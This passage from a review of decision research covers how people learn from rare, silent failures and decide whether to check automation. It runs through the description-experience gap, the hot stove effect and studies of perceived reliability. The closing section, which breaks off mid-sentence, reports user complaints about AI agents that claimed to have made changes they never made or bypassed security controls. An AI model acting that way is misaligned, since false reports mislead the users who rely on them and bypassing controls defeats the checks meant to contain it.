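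Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves a general version of this result for any distribution of outcomes. People's final average will tend to be too low if they take a larger second sample after a high first average, and too high if they take a larger one after a low first average. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate and does not arise if people fix the sample size in advance. It also disappears on average for an ideal learner who starts from a correct prior and gives less weight to smaller samples, though most such learners can still underestimate.

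The pharmacist may never collect enough samples for the bias to shrink. If she believes the failure rate is below break-even, she opens no bottles under the case-by-case rule, so she never sees the silent miscounts that could change her mind. Her estimate might have been reasonable when she formed it, but if the machine later deteriorates from 1 miscount in 10,000 to 1 in 100, she will find out only from customers.

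When failures persist, however, an operator who checks rarely still finds nearly every one, only later. If a temperature sensor sticks once in 1,000 hours of operation, on average, an operator who checks it every 10 hours will find a failure about every 1,005 hours, and an operator who checks every 100 hours will find one about every 1,051 hours. The second operator suffers much more damage but loses only about 4% of her evidence about the failure rate. Low estimates of the failure rate can therefore last much longer when failures come and go, such as miscounted bottles or a sensor that sticks and frees itself, than when they persist.

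People may also draw on more than the outcomes they saw. *Constructivist Coding* describes experiments in which participants learned from selective feedback and their performance did not suffer. They had partly reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task. This is somewhat reassuring, because a pharmacist who knows that dispensing machines sometimes miscount need not assume that an unopened bottle has the right count. She can infer from this knowledge that the error rate is above zero, but not whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000.

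### The hot stove effect

People can get stuck with estimates that are too pessimistic. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Someone who gets a bad result from an option tends to avoid it afterwards, so if the result was bad luck, she never finds out. If an early good result was luck, she keeps choosing the option and soon learns better. Denrell and March showed that people who learn by repeating their successes therefore avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even if they have no particular dislike of risk.

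A pharmacist whose machine fails silently makes the opposite error for the same reason. People correct a mistaken estimate when they keep collecting evidence, so the errors that last are those that lead them to stop. In the hot stove case, people learn about an option by using it, and a bad opinion of it leads them to use it less. The pharmacist learns about silent failures by checking the machine's work, which a good opinion of the machine makes less frequent.

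Both errors can start from the same event. Suppose the pharmacist finds a miscount among her first 20 bottles. If she keeps using the machine and opens more bottles, she will soon correct any overestimate of its failure rate. If she switches it off and counts by hand, she may go on thinking that it miscounts one bottle in twenty when the true rate is one in a thousand.

When a machine's failures are obvious without checking, only excessive distrust is likely to last. An operator who trusts the machine too much will use it more and notice its failures. An operator who trusts it too little may stop using it and learn nothing more. Many operators can't stop, however, because their employer requires them to use the system. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, found a parallel in first impressions of other people. Bad impressions last longer than good ones because they reduce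 further contact, but they are more likely to change in people who meet frequently anyway. Required use of a machine likewise corrects excessive distrust of it, and a required quota of checks would correct excessive trust when failures are silent.

People can also protect themselves by reacting more slowly to what they observe. Denrell and March found that slower learning and less reliable memory weaken the bias against options that started badly, but also make people persist longer with options that really are bad. In the pharmacy, someone who keeps opening bottles after a long clean run is less likely to keep an estimate of the failure rate that is too low. If the machine is in fact excellent, she also does more checks without finding an error.

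### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that cases are independent, that the failure rate stays constant, and that every check finds the failure if there is one. When any of these assumptions is false, a clean run is usually weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the rule of three implies.

Miscounts are not independent if they come in batches. Suppose the machine is calibrated once for each lot of 50 bottles, and a bad calibration spoils the whole lot. If the pharmacist opens every bottle in 600 lots and finds no miscount, she has 30,000 correctly counted bottles but only 600 independent observations. Her upper bound on the miscount rate is therefore 1 in 200, not 1 in 10,000. She could have obtained the same bound by opening one bottle from each lot, or 600 bottles in total.

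A similar problem arises if some bottles are riskier than others. Among 300 clean bottles picked at random, only about six would hold the sticky tablets from the earlier example. The 300 bottles support an overall failure rate below 1 in 100, but the six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% for sticky tablets. If the pharmacist avoids opening those bottles because they take longer to count, she learns nothing about how often they are wrong.

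If the failure rate changes, a clean run bounds only its average over the run, and the current rate may be much higher. Suppose the machine fills 29,000 bottles perfectly, then a part wears out and it begins to miscount 1 in 1,000. A pharmacist who opens every bottle still has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong in the next 1,000. She would then have 30,000 clean bottles, which would seem to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, when the current rate is ten times that. The rarer the failure, the longer the record she needs, and the less likely it is that the machine, its software and the tablets have all stayed the same throughout. If a technician replaced the counting mechanism a month ago, perhaps only the last 1,000 bottles are relevant, and the bound rises to 1 in 333.

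A clean run is also weaker evidence when the checks are unreliable. If a check detects an existing failure with probability d, the chance of finding nothing in n checks is (1 − pd)^n, and the upper bound on the failure rate p becomes 3/(dn). At the detection rate of 0.093 that Huang and colleagues inferred for their clinician, finding nothing wrong in 30,000 cases would support an error rate below about 1 in 930. The person could not discover this problem from their own record, because a poor checker and an excellent machine both produce long runs in which nobody finds anything.

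The pharmacist does not need to know d to apply the case-by-case rule. The rule uses only the product p × d, which she can estimate from how often she finds failures. If she has opened 3,000 bottles and found no miscount, she has reasonable evidence that her own checks, done as she now does them, are not worth $2 each. But if she often loses count, the same 3,000 bottles are poor evidence that the machine is accurate.

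## How people respond to rare events they learn about by experience

Psychologists have studied how people use records like the pharmacist's, mostly with small gambles in place of machines. They compare decisions from description, which people make after reading the probabilities, with decisions from experience, which people make after observing outcomes. The two often differ when one outcome is rare, and psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People who have only experience to guide them tend to choose as if the rare event were less likely than it is, which is known as underweighting.

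A pharmacist who underweighted miscounts would open too few bottles. She might do so because the bottles she opened happened to contain few miscounts, or because she found miscounts and took too little notice of them. Researchers have argued for twenty years about how much each cause contributes to the gap.

### Three laboratory procedures

In a typical experiment, participants see two buttons on a screen. Each button stands for a gamble whose outcomes and probabilities they don't know, and pressing it draws one outcome. Wulff and colleagues distinguish three versions. With free sampling, people press the buttons as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice for real money. With partial feedback, every press counts for money, and people see only what the button they pressed paid. With full feedback, they also see what the other button would have paid.

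The pharmacist's two "buttons" are opening a bottle and leaving it shut. If she opens it, she learns what the check achieved and what would have happened without it. If she leaves it shut, she learns neither, unless a customer complains. Of the three procedures, partial feedback is closest to her job, because what people learn depends on what they choose. But it is still more informative than her job, since a participant who presses the risky button sees the result. Free sampling is more like a trial period in which she tests a new machine before deciding how to use it. Full feedback is like working with a machine whose failures she always discovers.

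### The same gamble, described and experienced

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa a set of simple choices. One was between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Half the students read these figures, and the other half learned about them by sampling freely. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain option. Of the students who read the figures, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The samplers chose as if the rare event, winning nothing, hardly mattered.

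Greg Barron and Ido Erev had found a similar difference in 2003 with repeated choices and feedback. Their participants chose the same gamble 63% of the time, but only 20% of people took it when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the choice to them in 1979. However, Barron and Erev's participants also chose many times, while Kahneman and Tversky's chose once. Hertwig and colleagues removed this difference by using free sampling, and the gap remained.

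Another of their problems looks more like a decision about checking. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points, much as the pharmacist chooses to check, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Of the 25 people who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of the 25 who sampled.

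Most of this difference came from 12 of the 25 samplers, who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied, so the gamble looked safe to them. All 12 took it. The other 13 had seen the loss at least as often as expected, and six of them (46%) took the gamble, compared with 36% in the description group. With so few people, that remaining difference could easily be chance.

Hertwig and colleagues also found that people relied more on their later draws. The second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so this habit would lead people to underweight it even after sampling for a long time.

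### How large the gap is

Wulff and colleagues pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people to measure the gap across studies. In most of the experience data people sampled freely, but in 21 of the 80 data sets the experimenter fixed the number of draws. In the free-sampling studies, choices consistent with underweighting rare events were on average 9.7 percentage points more common when people learned from experience than when they learned from a description. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare event became rarer. The gap almost disappeared when both options were risky.

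The larger figure is probably more relevant to checking, because the operator knows in advance how much time and effort a check takes. It is less clear how far the effect of rarity extends. The rarest outcome in Hertwig and colleagues' problems had a probability of 2.5%, while the pharmacist may be dealing with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples, which often missed a possible outcome, were the largest cause of the gap. But small samples did not account for all of it. The researchers picked out 3,681 decisions in which the frequencies people had observed were within 10% of the true probabilities, so sampling error was nearly zero. A gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough of these decisions to analyse. Other researchers have tried to remove sampling error by design, for example by making people draw 100 times, or by giving one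 group a description of the frequencies another group had observed. The gaps they found ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8.

People also made fairly good use of the samples they had. When a sample had missed a possible outcome, they chose the option that had paid better in the sample 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the sample included every possible outcome. People who read descriptions chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. This does not necessarily mean the samplers were better at choosing, because small samples exaggerate the difference between two options and make the choice look easier than it is. Still, many people who chose the worse option by the true probabilities had picked the one that did better in their sample.

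### The dispute over causes

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could explain the 2004 results without a new theory of how people weigh probabilities. They raised a further objection in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* (2009). A description lists every possible outcome, but a person who samples and never draws the loss of 32 points does not know that such a loss exists, so it makes little sense to say that she gives it too little weight.

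This objection matters for operators because they usually know what can go wrong. The pharmacist knows that dispensing machines miscount, even if hers never has. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022) reports that studies that told participants the possible outcomes before they chose found little underweighting, and some found the reverse. If so, the standard free-sampling experiments may exaggerate how much an informed operator would neglect a failure she has not yet seen.

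Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment: biased samples, dislike of unknown probabilities, the difference between reading a percentage and watching a sequence, and imperfect memory. Participants valued gambles based on virtual decks of cards in two colours. One group read the percentage of each colour, and four others learned about the decks by sampling, under conditions that let the researchers vary one factor at a time. In a direct comparison of choices, only biased samples produced a significant gap by themselves.

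Cubitt and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model of how people weigh probabilities. The results indicated that a smaller gap might remain without biased samples, through some mixture of the other factors. They also indicated that people gave rare events too much weight even when they had learned about them by sampling. The wider evidence on this last point is divided. Wulff and colleagues list analyses of how people weigh probabilities in decisions from experience, and among these, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting.

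Part of the disagreement may come from treating an observed frequency as a known probability. Klingebiel and Zhu give the example of a manager who can keep an old product, for a return of $2 million, or launch a new one that returns either $12 million or nothing. The new product is the better bet if its chance of success is above 16.7%. The manager would know it was better if she were told that the chance was exactly 20%, but she has only seen five similar launches, one of which succeeded. If she thought all success rates equally plausible beforehand, there is a 26% chance that the old product is the better bet.

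Klingebiel and Zhu compared three groups to separate the effect of having only a sample from the effect of drawing it oneself. One group drew samples, another read a written record of the same samples, and the third read the same frequencies stated as exact probabilities. Those who drew samples gave rare events less weight than those who read the record, who gave them less weight than those who read exact probabilities. So drawing the samples made a difference, but part of the apparent effect of experience comes from having less information.

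That response may or may not be a mistake. A single decision should depend on the mean of the possible success rates, as Howard showed for failure rates. The manager began by assuming that all success rates were equally plausible, so after one success in five, the mean is 2 in 7, or 29%. The sample therefore favours the new product more strongly than a stated probability of 20% does, even though it leaves her less certain. Keeping the old product merely because she was unsure would be an error, unless she had some other reason to avoid risk.

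### A known cost against a reliability learned by use

Most of these experiments either describe both options or let people sample both, whereas an operator often faces a mix of the two. The pharmacist knows that opening a bottle takes a minute, but she has learned about the machine's reliability by using it.

In the first experiment of *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025), 219 students each made 112 choices between two gambles. Some students read descriptions of both gambles, some sampled both, and some read about one and sampled the other. To remove sampling error from the comparison, the researchers used the frequencies that people had observed to estimate how each group weighed outcomes and probabilities.

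People who read descriptions of both gambles weighed the information differently from people who sampled both. But people in the mixed group, who read about one gamble and sampled the other, weighed the two alike. They showed no general preference for either, and they tended to draw more samples from their one sampled gamble than people who sampled both drew from each. A second experiment was designed to replicate the first with a more varied group of people online.

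People may therefore treat a reliability they have learned by use differently depending on what they compare it with. A researcher who measured underweighting in choices between two sampled gambles could not assume that the same correction applies to the pharmacist. But Tiede and colleagues' participants could draw as many outcomes as they liked for free before choosing, while the pharmacist has to pay for each bottle she opens.

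### Deciding again and again whether to check

Operators also have to decide repeatedly whether to check, which free sampling does not capture. In *Click or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016) had 48 people make 100 such decisions in a row. In each round, participants pressed either "Check" or "Continue". Continuing won 2 points on 90% of rounds and lost 11 on the rest, for an average gain of 0.7. Checking deducted 1 point but prevented the large loss, for an average gain of 0.8. Nobody told the participants these figures, but after every round they saw how many points each choice would have won or lost.

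In the first round 71% of participants checked, in the second 54%, and in the third 23%. Over all 100 rounds they checked 41% of the time, although checking was the better policy throughout. Roth and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people recall between one and nine past rounds and choose whatever would have paid best in those rounds. Most samples of that size contain no large loss, so checking looks like a waste. The model predicted a checking rate of 34%.

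These participants had full feedback, and by the end a typical one had seen about ten large losses. But even a participant who remembered every round perfectly and always picked the choice with the better average so far would check on only about 54% of rounds over the whole experiment, so misuse of the evidence does not explain all of the missed checks. Checking would have the better average only if large losses had occurred on more than 1 round in 11. The true frequency is 1 in 10, which is so close that after 100 rounds there is still a 45% chance that continuing has the better average.

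The actual participants checked on 41% of rounds. A benchmark based on the true probabilities requires a check on every round, so they fell short of it by 59 percentage points. The perfect record-keeper would fall short by about 46 points, so poor use of the evidence accounts for roughly the other 13. The split would be different if checking had a larger advantage, because the record would favor checking more reliably.

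The same tendency can produce too much checking. In another version, checking usually won a point but lost 10 points on one round in ten, as when a driver looks at a phone. Checking was the worse policy, but people did it 64% of the time. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) used gambles with the same payoffs and no mention of checking, and its human participants chose the losing gamble 71% of the time. The perfect record-keeper would choose the losing option on about 46% of rounds in both experiments, so the shortfall due to poor use of evidence is larger here, at 18 and 25 percentage points.

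Horowitz and Plonsky's participants became more cautious after a loss, but not for long. After losing 10 points on the gamble, they chose it again on the next round 67% of the time, compared with 78% after a win. Their willingness to gamble peaked three rounds after a loss, then gradually declined. Forgetting old losses would not by itself explain this pattern. Participants may have been looking for regularities in a sequence that had none, and expecting a loss to be followed by a safe spell.

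The evidence that people neglect failures they have seen is stronger for experiments in which they choose repeatedly than for those in which they sample the options freely and then choose once. Repeated choice is also closer to an operator's daily work, although operators get worse feedback than participants do.

Roth and colleagues also found that people respond more to how often checking pays off than to its average payoff. In one experiment, checking was the best policy on average but never the best choice in any single round. Cutting its cost to a fifth raised the checking rate from 18% to 27%. When the researchers instead kept the original cost and added a small bonus for checking, the rate rose to 60%. Both changes gave checking the same average value, so the usual cost formulas would treat them as equivalent, but the bonus made checking the best choice in three rounds out of four.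 If the pharmacist's machine is good, nearly every bottle she opens wastes her time, even if she can count a little faster.

### Safety devices outside the laboratory

In 2006, Eldad Yechiam, Erev and Barron reported a similar decline among people using a real safety device. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which a driver could remove to deter thieves. After two weeks, most of them had stopped removing it. Erev has since presented this as a general pattern in which a description of a rare danger first makes people too sensitive to it, and experience then leads most of them to behave as if "it won't happen to me".

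The drivers would have noticed a theft at once, so silent failures cannot explain why they stopped removing the panel. Two weeks without a theft could not have taught them much about a risk that might materialize once in several years, but they could quickly learn how tiresome it was to remove the panel every time they parked. The fact that a driver stopped does not show why. Some may have underweighted the risk of theft, while others may have kept the same view of the risk but found the panel more trouble to remove than they had expected.

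People can neglect precautions for other reasons. Zohar and Erev (2006), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, tried to explain why workers' safety depends so much on pressure and rewards from supervisors, even though the workers' own lives are at stake. One cause they named is that people underweight rare or uncertain outcomes. They also pointed out that the benefits of working safely often come late and that some go to other people. A pharmacist who has an accurate idea of how often her machine fails may still skip checks because a miscount would be the customer's problem.

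### Why a true-rate benchmark cannot separate bad luck from bad reasoning

A researcher computes a true-rate benchmark from the actual failure rate, whether or not the operator could know it. Suppose two pharmacists each have a faulty machine that miscounts 1 bottle in 500, but the manufacturer has told them that this model miscounts about 1 in 10,000. Checking is worthwhile if the machine miscounts more than 1 bottle in 1,000, so by a true-rate benchmark both should open every bottle.

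One operator opens 1,000 bottles, finds every count correct and stops checking. A machine as error-prone as hers would produce 1,000 correct counts in a row about 14% of the time. Her results were consistent with the manufacturer's figure, so if she had good reason to trust it, stopping was sensible, even though her sample was unrepresentative.

Her colleague also opens 1,000 bottles. She finds two miscounts in the first 500 and none in the rest, and then she stops too. If the manufacturer's figure were right, only about one in 200 such runs would have two or more miscounts. She has strong evidence that her machine is faulty, but she gives more weight to the recent bottles, which had no miscounts.

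Both pharmacists are equally complacent by the true-rate benchmark, since both now open no bottles when they should open all of them. But they need different help. The pharmacist whose run had no miscounts lacked information about her machine, and more careful reasoning could not have supplied it. Her colleague had that information, and a written tally of miscounts next to the machine might have been enough to keep her checking.

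The two errors are harder to tell apart when people keep their own samples small. In a free-sampling experiment, another draw takes about a second, so it is fair to ask why someone stopped after 14 draws. But the pharmacist pays $2 for each bottle she opens, so she may have good reason to stop while she still knows little. To tell bad luck from bad reasoning, a researcher would have to record which failures each operator had seen before she cut back her checks, and what each extra check would have cost her.

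## How well operators estimate the reliability of automation

Human factors researchers have run versions of the gambling experiments with automated aids in place of buttons. They often ask people to estimate how often the aid is right, and this estimate is called the aid's perceived reliability. People in the 2019 eye-tracking study divided their attention about equally among the displays. Such estimates could show whether they had not learned which displays failed more often, or had learned it but not acted on it.

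*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines two ways an estimate can be wrong. Its experiment varied how much people used a decision aid and how conspicuous the aid's errors were. People are sensitive if they give a more reliable aid a higher estimate, and calibrated if their estimate matches the true figure. Suppose a pharmacist thinks one machine fills 80% of bottles correctly and another 90%, when the true figures are 98% and 99.99%. She is sensitive but badly calibrated. If the break-even failure rate is 1 in 1,000, her estimates imply that she should open every bottle from both machines, although she should leave the second machine's bottles shut.

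### Estimates after every case

Hutchinson and colleagues published three experiments in 2022 that tracked perceived reliability case by case. Students at the University of Western Australia sorted vessels on a map into six types. For each vessel, they classified it themselves, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. Finally, they used a slider from 0 to 100% to estimate how likely the next recommendation was to be correct.

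| Experiment | Cases | True reliability | What the researchers told participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for 40 cases, then 75% | Nothing |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 cases | Nothing |
| 3 | 160 | 90%, except for a drop to 70%, 50% or 30% in cases 41 to 80 | That the aid's past record was 90% |

Participants were sensitive to reliability but poorly calibrated. They underestimated the aid at first, and when its reliability changed, their estimates moved towards the new level without fully reaching it. With this kind of lag, people underestimate an aid that is better than they expected and overestimate one that has just got worse. For example, a pharmacist could underestimate a good machine's reliability for months, then overestimate it in the weeks after a part wears out.

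Estimates also fell sharply right after an error. In these experiments they should have risen slightly, because the researchers had fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block of eight or ten, so an error made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right. Participants could not have known this. In ordinary work, an error may be the first sign that a sensor has failed, so a sharp drop in the estimate is easier to defend.

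Some of the underestimation may come from the method. The slider returned to 50% before every judgement, which could have pulled answers towards the middle of the scale. For an aid that is right 90% of the time, this would lower the estimates and make operators seem to distrust it.

### A fast learner and a slow one

Strickland and colleagues (2024) used the same data to study how people arrive at their estimates. They fitted eight models to the judgements of 240 participants. One of the simplest is the delta rule, in which a person corrects her estimate after each case by a fixed share of her error:

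new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. A higher α gives more weight to the latest case and less to earlier ones.

The model that fitted best overall runs two delta rules side by side, one fast and one slow. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, in which case she reports the fast one. In the condition that began at 95% reliability, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 30 percentage points. Suppose a person with these values has both estimates at 95% when the aid makes an error. The slow estimate falls to 92% and the fast one to 62%. They now differ by just over 30 points, so she reports 62%. If the next recommendation is correct, the gap falls below the threshold and she reports 92% again.

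A single delta rule could not reproduce this pattern. A learning rate high enough to match people's reactions to the latest error made the rule's estimates drift too much over the longer run.

The slow rate also helps explain why people underestimated a good aid. In the first experiment, participants with the 90% aid began with an average estimate of 78%, according to the model. At a rate of 0.03, this starting estimate still carries about 30% of the weight after 40 cases, so the slow estimate would have reached only about 86%.

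Participants varied a good deal around these averages. For 83% of them, one model clearly fitted best, but the best model differed between people. One of the models assumes that the aid's reliability never changes, which would match a pharmacist who kept a tally and gave every opened bottle equal weight. It fitted best in at most 9% of the clear cases in any condition, and in only 4% when reliability really was constant. A model with no learning fitted best in between 4% and 47%, depending on the condition.

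The participants also had better evidence than most operators. They learned the right answer every time, so the aid had no silent failures. They had only one task, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busier operators may stop updating their estimates for a while and rely on earlier ones.

### Noticing that an aid has got worse

Tan and colleagues (2026) tested smaller drops in reliability than the large ones in the vessel experiments. Their 60 participants used an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 5%, 10% or nothing, without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses when participants first reported a failure. It estimates the loss of reliability at which half of them would have reported a failure within a given number of cases, from 20 to 100. This loss was smaller when participants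 had seen more cases. From the middle of the experiment on, it was larger for aids that had started at 90% than for those that had started at 75%.

People therefore don't notice a change in reliability after any fixed number of cases, and even someone who kept perfect records would often need more than 100 cases to detect one. Suppose she counts every error of an aid that used to be 90% reliable and accepts no more than about a 4% chance of a false alarm. After 20 cases, she should conclude that reliability has fallen if she has counted at least five errors. This rule would detect a fall to 85% only 17% of the time and a fall to 80% only 37% of the time. After 100 cases, the threshold would be 16 errors, and the detection rates would rise to 43% and 87%.

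People may have watched the better aid just as carefully, despite its higher threshold. An aid that starts at 75% makes more errors whether or not it deteriorates, so people who report a problem after a certain number of errors will report it sooner, sometimes when nothing has changed. In the reanalysis, reports also rose more steeply with the size of the drop in reliability when the aid had started at 90%, which would be expected if its deterioration was easier to tell from bad luck.

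If a machine miscounts 1 bottle in 10,000, a drop of five percentage points in its reliability would make miscounts about 500 times as common. A pharmacist who could notice that drop within 100 bottles might still miss a tenfold increase in miscounts for years.

### What people do with a stated reliability

Operators usually get a reliability figure from a manufacturer or employer before they start using a system. In a short 2016 paper, *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues pointed out that most studies had let people learn about reliability only through use. They proposed comparing the two ways of learning directly, with a tool that warns of phishing emails.

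Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which people looked for phishing emails with the help of an automated detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether they told people what it was, and whether they gave feedback. Feedback brought people's trust closer to the detector's actual reliability, both in their ratings and in their behaviour. Telling people the reliability raised only the trust they reported.

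In an online experiment on the same task, 510 people each classified 20 emails with a detector that was right 60% or 90% of the time. Higher reliability and feedback both made people more accurate, but stating the detector's reliability as a percentage did not by itself. People agreed too readily with the 60% detector when all its errors were missed phishing emails, and feedback reduced this.

Experience is a poor way for operators to learn about rare failures. In 20 emails, the 90% detector makes about two errors and the 60% detector about eight, so people can quickly tell them apart from feedback. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would make no errors in 20 emails 98% of the time. People would then learn almost nothing from feedback and would have to rely almost entirely on the stated figure.

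People don't simply adopt a stated reliability figure. In Hutchinson and colleagues' third experiment, participants learned at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time. The starting estimates that best fitted their answers averaged between 77% and 84%, depending on the condition.

High reliability can also change how people monitor a system. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which each participant completed 16 trials with an automated system. The researchers made the system 50%, 75% or 100% reliable and described its reliability in positive or negative terms. When the system was more reliable, people trusted it more but had poorer situation awareness, meaning that they knew less about what was happening around the car. If a system really is 100% reliable, monitoring it less may be a sensible way to save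 effort.

### When the automation fails only once

In most of these experiments the aid made errors regularly. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to the working conditions of people who operate reliable machines. They used the same three flight tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment, but the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three tasks, another watched only the engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task, in which people wait for an occasional signal.

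People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they had no automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who watched only the engine display did equally well early and late.

The decline is consistent with people seeing the automation work, raising their estimate of its reliability and looking elsewhere. But Molloy and Parasuraman found the same decline in the simple vigilance task, so tiredness or boredom could cause it without any learning about automation. The group that watched only the engine display saw the same long spell of good performance and did not get worse. So if people did come to trust the automation more, this seems to have affected their monitoring only when they had something else to do. As in 1993, the detection results can't show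 whether these operators looked too rarely.

Researchers also disagree about what is special about a first failure. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity in people watching automated agents make errors, describes a "first failure effect" in which the first failure someone experiences strongly shapes how they deal with the system afterwards. That effect concerns what people do after noticing a failure. Evidence is mixed for the separate claim that operators miss the first failure more often than later ones. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment cannot test this claim because it had no second failure for comparison. Even in experiments with several failures, people have had the least practice at recognizing one when the first occurs, so a higher miss rate could reflect lack of practice rather than trust in the automation.

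### Overestimating failures and neglecting them

If people underestimate reliability, they overestimate how often the automation fails. The choice experiments in the last section seem to show the opposite, since people behaved as if rare losses were even rarer than they were. A researcher who asked the pharmacist for an estimate might therefore expect her to open too many bottles, then watch her work and find that she opens too few.

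Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that the same people can overestimate the chance of a rare event and still choose as if it were rarer than it is. In each of 100 rounds, 24 students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is also an average loss of 3. They saw the results of both options after every round, and from round 51 on they also estimated the chance of the large loss in the next round. They took the gamble 80% of the time, even though their average estimate was 27%, which would have made its average loss 5.4 points. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the large loss and chose as if it were lower than 15%.

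Estimates and choices even moved in opposite directions after a large loss. Students gambled less, even though they thought another such loss was less likely (18%, against 28% after other rounds). Barron and Yechiam report a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After a suicide bombing, people behaved more cautiously even though they believed that the risk had gone down.

Estimates and choices were not unrelated, however. In 36 of 49 rounds, the students who gave higher estimates were less inclined to gamble.

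Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same group averages in three experiments but doubted that people were contradicting themselves. They argued that most participants believed the losses followed a pattern and tried to predict the next one. Suppose a student thinks a loss comes about every fourth round. On three rounds she puts the chance at 5% and gambles, and on the fourth she puts it at 90% and takes the certain loss. Her average estimate is 26% and she gambles 75% of the time, which is close to what Barron and Yechiam observed. Each choice fits the estimate she made just before it, and her only mistake is seeing a pattern in a random sequence.

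The format of the question also contributes. When an event is rare, random errors in people's answers have more room to go up than down, so they pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Szollosi and colleagues found that estimates were closer to the truth when people only had to estimate and were paid for accuracy. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* reports that paying people for accurate estimates weakened the combination of underweighting and overestimation, but accurately describing the probability to them did not remove it.

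In Barron and Yechiam's gambles, students thought a loss less likely just after one had occurred, but Hutchinson and colleagues' participants thought an automated aid more likely to err just after it had erred. Earlier work by Ayton and Fischer, which Barron and Yechiam cite, may explain the difference. It concluded that people expect streaks when they think they are watching someone's performance, and reversals when they think they are watching a device such as a roulette wheel. Hutchinson and colleagues' participants may have treated the aid more like a colleague whose performance had temporarily dropped.

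An operator's stated estimate of reliability is therefore a poor substitute for observing what the operator does. In Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, participants' acceptance of the aid's advice matched their reliability estimates in some respects but not in others. Accepting the advice also differed from declining to check it, because participants had already classified every vessel themselves.

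To tell whether an operator misjudged the failure rate or failed to act on her own judgement, a researcher would need her estimate just before each decision about whether to check. An average over the whole session would hide changes from round to round, such as those of the student who expects every fourth round to be a loss.

### From one error in ten to one in 10,000

Most of the aids in these experiments erred in 5% to 25% of cases, and some erred much more often. If a pharmacist's machine miscounts 1 bottle in 10,000, its failure rate is far below this range, so applying the results to her requires extrapolation. Her estimate would also be hard to measure, because the lowest failure rate above zero that she could report on a slider marked in whole percentages is 1%, which is 100 times the true rate.

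The learning model gives one reason to expect the error to change direction as failures become rarer. Suppose the pharmacist opens every bottle and updates her estimate at the slow rate of 0.03. When she finds a miscount after a long clean run, her slow estimate of the failure rate jumps from nearly zero to 3%, which is 300 times the true rate. Each correct bottle then reduces it by 3%, so it falls below 1 in 10,000 after about 190 more bottles. Miscounts are 10,000 bottles apart on average, so her estimate is too high for about 2% of the time and too low for the rest, although it is correct on average over the years.

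This would matter more if her machine miscounted more often. Suppose it miscounts 1 bottle in 500, twice the break-even rate, so she should open every bottle. After a miscount, her slow estimate falls below break-even once she has opened about 112 correct bottles in a row, and there is an 80% chance that the next 112 will be correct. If she then stops checking, she'll see nothing that could raise her estimate again. With a slower learning rate of 0.01, she would keep checking for longer, but there would still be a 63% chance that she stops before the next miscount.

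Hutchinson and colleagues' participants each saw at most 160 cases, so their data cannot show how people weigh a failure that happened 5,000 cases ago. People may remember a rare and alarming failure for much longer than the model implies, and someone who writes miscounts down does not have to rely on memory.

### Users of AI agents and the failures they have met

The same question about experience arises when people delegate work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent claiming to have made a change it never made, or bypassing a security control. They then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on these complaints. Each user rated five kinds of failure, which gave 365 ratings. Users had experienced the failure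 in 187 of these, had not experienced it but thought it plausible in 114, and thought it implausible in 64.

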